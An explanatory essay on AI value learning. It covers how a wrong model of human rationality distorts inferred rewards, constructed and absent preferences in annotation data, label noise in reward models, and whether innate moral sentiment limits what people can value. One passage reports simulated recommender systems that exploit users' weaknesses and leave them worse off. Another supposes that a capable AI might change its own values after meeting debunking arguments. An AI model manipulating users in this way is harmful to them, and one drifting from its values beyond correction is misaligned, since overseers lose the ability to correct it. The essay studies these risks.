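Suppose Tom orders lemon cake nine times and chocolate cake once. A friend ordering for him can safely choose lemon. The friend assumes that Tom usually picks the flavour he likes better, which hardly anyone would dispute. Christiano accepts that such inference works in narrow domains like this one, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another, which fits the success of Google Maps' route recommendations.

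The friend also had to make an assumption, as the theorem requires, but the necessary assumption can be trivial, so the theorem does not make every inference about values equally doubtful. Christiano worries about decisions whose consequences spread well beyond a narrow domain, such as designing a city or running a company, where he thinks a simple error model probably won't work. Any model we use there will be wrong to some degree, so it matters how much a small error in the planner affects the values we infer.

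### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022) studied this question mathematically in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They found that a learner that assumes perfect choice has no guarantee of learning correctly if that assumption is wrong in any way. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will still identify the best policies, whatever pattern the person's mistakes follow, provided that the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. But if it has to rank all policies correctly, it can be wrong only about β, the person's reliability. If Tom is weak-willed, even the guarantee about the best policies doesn't cover him, because his most frequent choice at night is then the worse one.

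Under every standard model, an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor, or is wrong about what the person's actions lead to, can infer the wrong values. Observers usually have to assume both. Rawat and Rust give a formula for the number of unknowns when an observer must infer someone's discount factor, rewards and beliefs together. In the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 431 unknowns, and the policy provides only 30 numbers from which to infer them.

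Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a small mistake about the discount factor can lead to a large mistake about values. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the two rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, which means they are more or less unrelated. However small the mistake about the discount factor, it is impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward function will be less than 0.5 from the true one.

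To adapt their explanation to Tom, suppose he is a Boltzmann chooser with a β of 1 who eats the cake on 95% of nights. Eating must then be worth 3 more to him than skipping, counting both the pleasure at night and the discounted value of the morning after. His real discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.91. One account that fits gives the cake a reward of 12.1 and the morning after a reward of −10, since 12.1 − 0.91 × 10 = 3. Another gives the cake −361 and the morning after 400, since −361 + 0.91 × 400 = 3. With the real discount factor, eating is worth 12.1 − 0.9 × 10 = 3.1 on the first account. On the second it is worth −361 + 0.9 × 400 = −1, so an assistant that adopted the second account would hide the cake.

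It is not believable that Tom hates cake and loves the morning after by such enormous amounts. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analyse the worst case, where a single counterexample defeats a guarantee, and that ruling out some reward functions in advance might remove the counterexamples. But larger mistakes about the discount factor need less extreme numbers. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.8, an account on which the cake is worth 35 and the morning after −40 fits Tom's behaviour, since 35 − 0.8 × 40 = 3. With the real factor of 0.9, eating is again worth −1. This account is not absurd, and published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely.

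This also explains why a moderate mistake about Alice's discounting caused so little error. The calculation assigned rewards only to the donut and the café meal, so a large reward at one step could not offset a large penalty at another. Restrictions like this can make inference much more reliable, but only if the person's real values satisfy them.

Experimental results are less alarming than the worst case. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a study by Chan and colleagues that tried many models of human error from psychology. It confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but also found that improving the model can reduce them. Better psychological models are therefore worth having, even though they don't guarantee an accurate result. It can be difficult to tell when a model is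 still bad. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a learner with the wrong model of choice still arrives at a well-defined reward function, which need not be the person's own.

Being wrong about an agent's beliefs can matter even when we know its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) showed this for AI agents in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. We know that it wants the best average outcome and that it correctly predicts how each treatment affects its usual patients. It then has to treat people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. It might believe that the first treatment would help 20% of these patients and the second 80%, or that the first would help 80% and the second 40%. Both possibilities fit everything the system has done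 so far, so we can't tell which treatment it will choose. They also prove that past behaviour narrows the possibilities and sometimes rules out a choice. But they assume that the agent always chooses optimally given its beliefs, which we can't assume about Tom.

### What else a system learns from people's mistakes

A system that corrects for Tom's mistakes has to represent them, and it could use that knowledge against him. Gorman and Armstrong simulated recommendation systems that chose one video a day for each of 150 imaginary users. Whether a user watched a video to the end depended on how well it matched their preferences, such as genre, and exploited their weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. Most of the systems tried only to get the user to watch the video.

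The system given full information about the users succeeded about 77% of the time, but it left them worse off than if they had done something else, with an average reward of −2.4. A system that always chose the video the user would like best succeeded only 46% of the time, with an average reward of about 3. Of the systems that started with partial information, the one given only the users' weaknesses did more harm at first than the one given only their preferences. Both moved towards −2.4 as they learned the rest from what people watched.

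Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI system to have information about people's irrationalities than about their values, and that it should learn values directly instead of inferring them from behaviour and biases. The simulation only weakly supports this general claim, because its designers decided that users gain nothing from videos that exploit their weaknesses. It is also hard to see how a system could learn values directly, since even Tom's own statements need interpreting. The simulation does show that the harm depended on each system's goal. The only system that left users better off also had full information about their weaknesses, but it chose what they would like best.

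## The view that preferences are constructed when people are asked

Too many accounts of Tom's values fit his behaviour, but on each of them he had definite values for a learner to find. Some psychologists doubt that people always have definite values. In their view, people choosing between two options often have no ranking of them in memory, and two questions about the same options can lead them to construct opposite answers.

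### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The classic evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered people pairs of bets such as this one:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The safe bet is worth 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 on average and the long shot is worth 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94, so they differ almost only in risk.

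In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If both answers came from a single ranking, the bet a student chose would also get the higher price. But every time 127 of the students had chosen the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot.

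Careless students would have made mistakes in both directions, but those who had chosen the safe bet priced the long shot higher 83% of the time, while those who had chosen the long shot priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either. They rated the strength of their preference for the safe bet, on a scale from 1 to 4, at an average of 3.10 when their prices contradicted it and 3.06 when their prices agreed with it.

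Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute this to people using different methods for the two tasks. To name a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually not far enough, so the $16 prize raises the price of the long shot. Choosing has no such starting point, so other features of the bets count for more. A second experiment with 49 pairs supported this. People chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time when it carried the smaller one, but the size of the loss had no such effect on their prices. A larger prize on the long shot was associated with higher prices for it, but not with more people choosing it.

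Higher stakes reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. They made every choice and named every price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. When students chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher 11% of the time. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

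Lichtenstein and Slovic also transcribed part of an interview with a student who had gone through this procedure. All three times, he had chosen a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. He had priced the first bet at 400 points each time, and the second at 500, 650 and 550. Lichtenstein pointed out that she could sell him the second bet for 550 points, swap it for the first, which he preferred, and then buy the first back for 401, leaving him with no bet and 149 fewer points. He saw the problem and said he might change something, but he didn't think the second bet was worth less than 400, and he was sure he would be happier playing the first.

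His answers were far too steady to be noise. But they don't show that he had no preferences, because people's answers are largely consistent within each method of asking. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, inferred what each bet was worth to people from their repeated choices between the bet and various sums of money. The reversals largely disappeared. When the same people had to name prices, the reversals came back strongly. So people's choices mostly agree with one another, but no single ranking governs both their choices and their prices.

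This matters when developers decide how to collect feedback. A dataset containing only comparisons would not reveal a reversal, even though a different response might have ranked highest if the developers had asked for ratings.

### Answers from people who have no opinion

People also answer questions on which they have no view. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the earlier and later answers were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many respondents had never had a stable opinion. They may have answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later survey research found that the pattern of answers changes dramatically when people can say "I don't know".

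As with the contractor who rates a response differently on Monday and Friday, though, inconsistency alone doesn't prove a non-attitude. Some respondents may have changed their minds in the months between two surveys.

### Defending a choice one did not make

The psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall had people choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one, and asked for the reasons behind the choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened and otherwise gave confident, detailed reasons for a choice they had never made, an effect called choice blindness. With moral and political opinions, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps, but many still defended the reverse of what they had said. Some of the changes lasted, as people went on to favour the faces they wrongly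 believed they had chosen and changed how they intended to vote after their political answers were reversed.

Wu repeated the experiment with feedback on AI responses. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs. After half of the comparisons, workers saw a new page showing one response as their choice and were asked why they had selected it. Four times per worker, it was the response they had rejected. Workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. One worker chose a response about how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus, then praised the other response, which claims that Lucifer *is* a planet, as specific and accurate.

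Failing to notice a swap does not show that the original choice was arbitrary. Someone can choose for a good reason and then forget which text they chose, especially as the workers had only just read both texts for the first time and the new page had no label or second response to check against. People can also notice a swap and not mention it. Nine workers who had objected to none of their swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

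The workers' reasons also suggest that many of their choices had some basis. In 69 of the 200 cases (34.5%), the worker's reason matched the response they originally chose, even though the other one was on the screen. In 42 cases it matched the swapped response, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. AI models did most of this sorting, so the counts are approximate. The obvious test of whether the choices were arbitrary is to give the same person the same comparison again, which Wu leaves to future work.

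Choice blindness wouldn't corrupt an ordinary RLHF dataset, because the platform records the worker's click before anyone could swap the responses. Wu therefore studied corrupted labels separately, by reversing some of the labels in an existing dataset of 160,800 comparisons and training reward models on the altered data.

The Bradley-Terry formula can be used to estimate how wrong labels affect a reward model. Suppose people pick A over B 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.9. If a random 10% of the labels are reversed, A's share falls to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, and the gap falls to 1.8. Reversing 30% reduces the gap to about 0.75. A still gets the higher reward, so the gap shrinks considerably before the model starts to rank responses wrongly. Wu found this pattern in two reward models. The average gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model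 and 33% for the larger. With 10% wrong, the smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons dropped by less than one percentage point.

Wu's warning that developers can't rely on accuracy to detect bad labels is therefore sound. But Wu chose the error rates, so the experiment doesn't show how many real labels are wrong. In the most dramatic result, reversing the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. This result is limited too, because Wu reversed every label in each group. People are probably less stable on close calls, but that would make their answers unpredictable rather than consistently reversed.

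### Repeated ratings in two AI datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues came closer to a direct test by looking for cases where the same person had judged the same thing twice. They used two datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to AI models and rated the responses by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to participants. For *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators in the US rated how harmful various prompts were.

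Ghafouri and colleagues counted two ratings as inconsistent if the same person scored very similar prompts at least 15 points apart. They found inconsistent ratings in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

These rates exaggerate how often people contradict themselves. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the two responses were not identical, so the person may have thought that one was better. A check on 43,933 pairs gave a rate of 55%, but it probably has the same flaw. PRISM collected up to four models' responses to each opening prompt, and the purpose of rating them was to tell them apart.

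The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. By their classification, in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases the annotator gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, as a consistent person should.

The three remaining pairs, which they judged equivalent, are a better test. The two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to increase the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. A settled view of harm seems unlikely to produce both scores. Still, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and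 not every decision is convincing. In another pair, both prompts are requests for ways to find weaknesses in an app, but only one adds "without exploiting them".

For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 pairs down to 44 in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same, and sorted them by probable cause:

| Probable cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 (57%) | A routine reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
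| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Faulty measurement | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a remark about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

The finding that 57% had no opinion behind them applies only to these 44 cases. The researchers picked them because the scores conflicted, and they acknowledge that this rules out any estimate for feedback in general. They also sorted the cases by judgement, based partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content. They decided that nobody could have one about greetings, so, unsurprisingly, all 18 cases with generic content ended up under "no opinion".

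Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two responses from the same model together, and these were sometimes identical. One prompt among the 44 is a remark that someone is "confused and befuddled", which a person is unlikely to have typed in two separate conversations. If the identical responses were on the screen together, the person may have felt obliged to score them differently.

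Ghafouri and colleagues claim that leaving out the inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful in 18.6% of cases. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't explain how they got from these counts to 18.6%. Drawing from a random half would presumably flip some close verdicts too.

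A deeper problem is that the filter measures consistency by how much a person's scores vary across *different* prompts on the same theme, relative to how much their scores vary in general, rather than by repeated ratings. Someone who gives 90 to a request for ways to self-harm and 20 to a question about how to keep a relative safe would tend to count as less consistent than someone who gives 90 to both. The filter may therefore remove people who draw careful distinctions and keep those who react to the topic. This might also help explain why the "consistent" annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average.

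### When a 75% choice rate is a preference

A defender of ordinary preference learning can accept that people's answers vary without seeing this as a problem. If someone picks A over B 75% of the time, they have a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model represents as a reward gap of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to interpret a constructed preference. The person who scored the answer about Kanye West at 87 and 54 may have seen it once as balanced and once as evasive. If they care about both balance and candour, we can learn something about how they weigh the two from the average of many such scores.

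This reading works well when the variation is orderly. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a 1951 experiment in which people could accept or refuse a gamble with a 1/3 chance of losing 5 cents and a 2/3 chance of winning a prize that varied in size. The researchers offered each version up to 14 times over several weeks. One man always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16. For prizes in between, he accepted more often as the prize grew. Those answers look erratic individually, but together they show that he wanted the money and roughly how large a prize he needed to take the risk.

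An annotator who has no preference but always clicks on the response on the left will choose response A 75% of the time if A is on the left three times out of four. This record is identical to that of someone who slightly prefers A, so a reward model would learn to favour A in both cases. If the software put A on each side equally often, this annotator would choose A 50% of the time, and the reward gap between the two responses would fall to zero. Random answers would do less damage, because they only make real preferences look weaker.

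The reading also fails when the answer depends on how someone asks. The student in the interview always chose the safe bet and always put a higher price on the long shot. If half the questions are choices and half are prices, he favours the safe bet 50% of the time. If three-quarters are choices, he favours it 75% of the time. The percentage measures the mix of questions, and collecting more answers would only measure that mix more precisely.

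### Which judgements are stable

People's judgments seem to be most stable when the options are far apart. Among the pairs of equivalent prompts in PluriHarms, annotators were most consistent on two innocuous questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. They gave both an average score of 6 out of 100, and 89% of them scored the two within 15 points of each other. That figure was 63% for the prompts about finding weaknesses in an app, which could be research or an attack, and 58% for the reactor prompts.

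People's rankings may also be steadier than their scores. In the four pairs where one prompt was supposed to be worse, annotators clearly reversed the order only 8% of the time. But they usually gave the two prompts similar scores, so this shows that they rarely made gross errors, not that they could reliably detect the difference.

Existing convictions probably also help people notice swaps. People noticed more swaps of their moral and political opinions than of their choices between faces or AI responses. The experiments used different procedures, so the comparison is loose, but we expect people to remember a view they already held better than one they formed a minute ago.

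### How to tell noise from construction and absence of opinion

To separate these explanations, a researcher has to put the same comparison to the same person several times in the same form, and several more times in other forms. The other forms might swap the positions of the responses, reword the question or ask for ratings. The pattern across both kinds of repetition is informative:

| Explanation | Same form, repeated | Different forms |
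|---|---|---|
| Noise around a preference | Answers vary but favour one option | They favour the same option about as often |
| Constructed preference | Answers favour one option, perhaps every time | They favour another option, or the same one much more or less often |
| No opinion | Answers split evenly or follow something irrelevant, such as position | They still split evenly, or follow the irrelevant feature wherever it goes |

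The design can show that an answer depends on the wording, but not whether it should, because some changes of context give people a good reason to answer differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a cheap version of this as a routine check. Developers would repeat 5–8% of each annotator's items once, with at least 20 other items in between, so that each annotator sees 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. If most annotators are very consistent, this should catch the careless ones, but it can't reliably distinguish a weak preference from none. Someone who picks A 75% of the time will contradict themselves on an average of 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of repeats, and someone who picks at random will do so on 50%. Over 20 repeats, the first person would average 7.5 contradictions and the second 10, but the second would have eight or fewer about a quarter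 of the time.

Repeating fewer comparisons more often would be better. With 40 answers, asking 20 comparisons twice gives 20 pairs of answers to check against each other, while asking eight comparisons five times gives 80. People may remember what they said, so the repeats should be spread over several sessions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a gap of one to two weeks for their most thorough design.

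An even split is ambiguous, because a person who considers two responses equally good will pick each about half the time, as will a person with no opinion. Annotators therefore need separate buttons for "equally good" and "no opinion", and a researcher looking for non-attitudes should keep the "no opinion" answers in the dataset.

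## The view that innate moral sentiment limits what people can value

On the view that innate moral sentiment limits what people can value, immediate feelings such as alarm and disapproval come from a shared human nature and restrict what anyone could come to care about. Someone who sees a stranger kick a dog, for example, usually disapproves before thinking about it. An annotator with no settled view on a prompt about disabling a reactor's safety system may still feel alarmed by it and construct an answer from that feeling.

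### Feeling, sympathy and correction

The eighteenth-century philosophers Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and Adam Smith argued that people approve of conduct by feeling rather than by reasoning, a position now called sentimentalism.

Hutcheson, in *The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good* (1725, modernised text 2011), asked readers to imagine two men who do them equal good, one out of love and the other out of self-interest or because he is forced to. People feel differently about the two, so they can't be judging only by what they gain. Hutcheson concluded that humans have a moral sense, which makes kind motives please them as directly as a sweet taste does. He thought this sense was universal but denied that it consists of innate ideas. A child isn't born knowing that generosity is good, but is disposed to like it once able to recognise it. Because children recognise generosity later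 than they first taste and hear things, people easily mistake the liking for a product of upbringing.

In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume explained approval by sympathy, which passes feelings between people as one vibrating string moves others tuned like it. Someone who watches a surgeon's assistants heat the irons feels terror before the operation begins. In the same way, we approve of a generous character because we share the pleasure of the people who benefit from it. Hume thought that all human minds work alike in this respect, so no one can have a feeling that other people can't share to some degree. He also argued that politicians could not have invented morality, because a word like "praiseworthy" would mean nothing to people if they had no natural feeling of approval.

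People sympathize more with friends than with strangers, yet they esteem the same qualities equally whether they find them in China or in England. Hume explained this by arguing that people correct for their own position. A diligent servant may inspire more affection in his master than Marcus Brutus does in a history book, but the master doesn't call the servant the better man, because he knows he would feel more for Brutus if he were equally close to him. People need this general point of view because they could hardly talk to one another about character without it. Hume admitted that feelings often don't follow the correction, in which case people correct only what they say.

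Smith added the wish for approval. AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith's Impartial Spectator* explains that he thought people naturally sympathise with others and seek their approval, and that moral judgement grows out of matching one's own feelings with theirs. When those feelings conflict, people need a standard beyond any actual onlooker, so they gradually form the idea of an impartial spectator and use it to judge themselves and others.

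All three philosophers thought that people share a way of coming to approve of things, but people who share it can still hold many different values. Hume even described justice as a human invention. He thought people established its rules to serve their own interests, then came to approve of the rules through sympathy with everyone who benefits. People in a society with different rules might come to approve of them in the same way.

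### Judgements that nobody taught

The legal scholar John Mikhail gave a modern argument for innate moral structure, modelled on Noam Chomsky's theory of language. Chomsky argued that children could not work out a grammar from the sentences they hear without some innate knowledge of what grammars are like. Mikhail makes a similar argument about moral judgement. Most people think that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one, but may not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five, although the number of deaths is the same. Mikhail attributes the difference to a rule against harming someone as a means to an end, which is stricter than the rule about harm as a side effect. Children draw such distinctions too, although few adults could state the rule, let alone teach it, and Mikhail concludes that people have an innate moral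 grammar.

Mikhail's argument depends on how much children could learn from the evidence they have. Parents may never state the rule, but they react differently to deliberate and accidental harm, and a child might generalise from their reactions. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, accept Chomsky's argument but explain why it never settled the debate about language. Sceptics see grammar as a pattern children can observe in the world, so they can always hope that someone will discover a general learning method that finds it. Nobody can prove that a method not yet invented would fail. The debate over Mikhail's argument could reach the same stalemate.

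### A first draft that culture revises

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues make a looser claim. According to their moral foundations theory, natural selection gave people several kinds of moral intuition, each of which helped their ancestors with a recurring problem. The original foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and the team later added liberty. Braicovich (2022), in *Under- and Overspecification in Moral Foundation Theory*, quotes their core claim that everyone has a first draft of the moral mind, "organized in advance of experience", which culture can rewrite. For example, the loyalty intuition was originally triggered by evidence that a member of one's group was a traitor, but today a football fan might have the same feeling about a player who joins a rival club.

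Braicovich objects that the theory doesn't explain how something becomes a new trigger. If people have to notice a resemblance to the original trigger, they need considerable reasoning ability, yet Haidt's team traces every foundation except sanctity to a time before our species existed. If no resemblance is necessary, culture can attach almost any intuition to almost anything. Braicovich points out that the team still concludes that human nature is incompatible with socialist or communist societies. The theory as it stands doesn't support that conclusion or its opposite.

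This is a serious problem for using moral foundations to limit the values a learner considers. Even if everyone can feel loyalty, the learner can't use that to rule out loyalty to any particular thing. The evidence for the foundations is also incomplete. Braicovich notes that the child-development research the team usually cites concerns innate mental content in general, not the development of these particular intuitions.

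### Why some motivation has to be innate

Tooby and colleagues try to avoid the stalemate over language by arguing about motivation instead. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. People and other animals reliably do many of the things that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. They feed their young and avoid predators far more often than they would by chance.
2. To do so, they have to treat some outcomes as better than others.
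3. The senses don't detect value. An infant is something to care for to its mother, food to a predator and a home to a parasite, and nothing in its appearance dictates any of these responses.
4. A general learning method, such as logic or the association of events, can extract only what is in its input. It therefore can't discover from the senses alone what is worth pursuing.
5. Some valuations must therefore come from the evolved structure of the brain.
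6. No single innate standard could produce all the standards people use, so there must be many innate ones. Someone who chose food for its kindness, or friends for their flavour and calories, would do badly at both.

There is a strong case that some part of what people value is innate. Parents can teach children what to value by praising and scolding them, but only if the children already prefer praise to scolding. Reinforcement learning has the same requirement, since a system without a reward function has no basis for preferring one policy to another. Tooby and colleagues say that the existence of an innate core isn't open to sensible debate, and that the real disagreement is about its size.

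Their argument for a large core is weaker. People judge food and friends by different standards, but different standards can have a common origin. A child might come to like kind people because they bring food, warmth and comfort. Tooby and colleagues accept some explanations of this kind. They see no need for an innate desire to walk, for example, because walking gets people other things they want. Incest avoidance is harder to explain this way, since the harm of inbreeding appears in the next generation, too late for parents to learn from it by trial and error. Researchers therefore have to examine each motivation separately, and Tooby and colleagues concede that a century of work had made little progress towards a list of the innate ones.

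People who hold this view also point out that children in American cities often develop fears of snakes, spiders and the dark, but rarely of cars, stoves or stairs, which are more likely to hurt them. This is hard to explain if children learn fear only from their own experience of danger. But children also pick up fears from stories and from other people's reactions, so the pattern doesn't prove that a fear of snakes is innate.

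Even a large core might not limit people's values very tightly. Tooby and colleagues' examples include preferring living children to dead ones, social approval to disapproval, and sweet food to rotten food. Few moral disagreements are about these. By "innate" they mean that a trait develops reliably across the normal range of human environments, so an unusual environment might produce something different. They also cite evidence that people classify one another by race because of an evolved tendency to keep track of alliances. If so, the racial categories are a product of history, and the same innate tendency could support quite different loyalties.

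Tooby and colleagues think the brain reduces its many feelings to a single scale. An animal can't eat and flee at the same time, so it needs some way to compare hunger with fear. On this account, a reward function corresponds to something real in people, but it leaves out most of what distinguishes shame from disgust or grief.

### Building human nature into a learner

Several researchers have suggested starting value learning from innate motivation. In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay proposed separating human values into what humans share with other mammals, what human cognition adds, and what social and cultural history adds. For the shared part, they drew on affective neuroscience, which studies emotional systems found across mammals, such as those for fear, care and play. A learner could start by assuming that people have these drives and concentrate on how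 thought and culture have elaborated them. This would help it rule out inhuman values, but would help much less in choosing between human ones, because people with very different values all feel fear and care.

A bolder proposal is to define human values as the preferences about outcomes that evolution gave humans as a social species, and to direct AI systems to evolutionary psychology for the details. This is more plausible than treating reproductive success as what people really want, because it targets the preferences that evolution produced rather than the process that produced them. These preferences would rank only some outcomes. For example, they would put human extinction near the bottom but might not settle how much freedom a society should give up for cohesion.

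Evolved preferences can also conflict, as Tom's craving for sugar does with his wish to stay alive. There may be some that nobody should want a powerful AI system to serve, such as hostility to outsiders or a desire for dominance. Evolutionary psychology is also not yet ready for this role, because its hypotheses are much easier to propose than to test.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has focused on how innate drives produce learned values. He distinguishes parts of the brain that learn from scratch, including the cortex, from largely innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The innate circuits supply rewards for things like food and warmth and, he argues, for some social situations. The rest of the brain builds a model of the world and comes to value whatever it associates with those rewards. Suppose people have an innate drive to win the approval of those they admire.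 One child might learn to value honesty and another to value toughness, depending on whom they admire. On this account, the genome specifies the drive but not the particular values people learn through it.

Byrnes has to explain how an innate circuit could respond to something as complex as a friend's disappointment, even though people must learn what a friend is. Tooby and colleagues suggest a general answer. An innate system needs only a simple cue that picks out roughly the right things, such as the way a snake moves. Experience can then fill in a richer concept.

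### What an innate prior is worth

All these proposals would give the learner a prior, the odds it assigns to different accounts of people's values before it sees any feedback. Suppose one account predicts that people will choose response A over response B 60% of the time, and another predicts 40%. Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% account by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each choice of B divides them by 1.5. If the 60% account is true, ten choices will include on average six of A and four of B. The two extra choices of A multiply the odds by 1.5² = 2.25.

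A learner that starts with even odds needs a lead of about 11.3 to reach 99 to 1, because 1.5 to the power of 11.3 is roughly 99. The lead grows by two every ten labels, so this takes about 57 labels. A learner that starts at 20 to 1 in favour of the true account needs about 20 labels, because they have to multiply the odds by only 99/20 = 4.95. A learner that starts at 20 to 1 against the true account needs about 94, because they have to multiply the odds by 99 × 20 = 1,980.

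The prior therefore saves 37 labels if it is right and costs 37 if it is wrong. Either number is trivial for developers who collect comparisons by the thousand. A prior matters much more when the two accounts make similar predictions:

| Starting odds | Labels needed if the accounts predict 60% and 40% | If they predict 51% and 49% | If they predict the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 for the true account | 20 | 2,000 | No number is enough |
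| Even | 57 | 5,700 | No number is enough |
| 20 to 1 against the true account | 94 | 9,500 | No number is enough |

The accounts of Tom belong in the last column, so their odds remain the prior odds. Unlike a preference for simple explanations, an innate prior could make it very unlikely that Tom secretly wants to ruin his health, since hardly anyone does. But it helps much less in deciding whether he is contented or weak-willed, because both accounts describe ordinary people.

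If the prior is wrong in a case like Tom's, no amount of feedback on his behaviour will reveal the mistake. Developers would need evidence for the prior from other sources, perhaps neuroscience or studies of infants, twins and different cultures. They would also have to give unlikely accounts a probability above zero, because a learner can overcome odds of 20 to 1 against the truth if the labels are informative, but no feedback can raise a probability of zero.

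### Whether evolved feelings deserve authority

Even if researchers identified people's innate sentiments, it wouldn't follow that an AI system should act on them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that the evolutionary origin of values gives us reason to distrust them. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill because it shaped people's values regardless of whether they were correct.

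Some of these arguments challenge all moral values. Dale and Saad consider these the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to abandon so many beliefs at once. Others challenge particular values, such as retribution, self-interest or the priority of humans over other animals. These narrower arguments could still change what a developer should want a system to learn. For example, contractors might favour their own group because of an evolved bias they would reject if they understood its origin.

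Dale and Saad point out that even an unsound debunking argument could reduce people's confidence in their values, and that a capable AI system might change its own values after encountering one. They don't claim that the debunking arguments succeed. Ordinary RLHF would give little protection, because feedback on everyday tasks doesn't teach a system how to respond to such arguments. Training on the arguments themselves would be difficult because experts disagree about them. Dale and Saad therefore recommend systems that err on the side of changing their values too little, and whose mistakes people can correct.

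A sentimentalist can reply that there is no independent moral truth that human feelings could fail to match. An article in the *Blackwell International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2012) describes sentimentalism as the view that human reactions are the foundation of ethics and that there is no moral reality beyond the natural world. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. Showing that people's attitudes might have been different wouldn't debunk the rules of etiquette, because those attitudes make them the rules.

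Dale and Saad argue that this reply protects moral beliefs less than it seems. Suppose moral truths are whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection. Someone who thinks wasting food is always wrong might give up that belief after learning how it evolved. The evolutionary facts would then be evidence against the belief, even though morality depended entirely on human attitudes.

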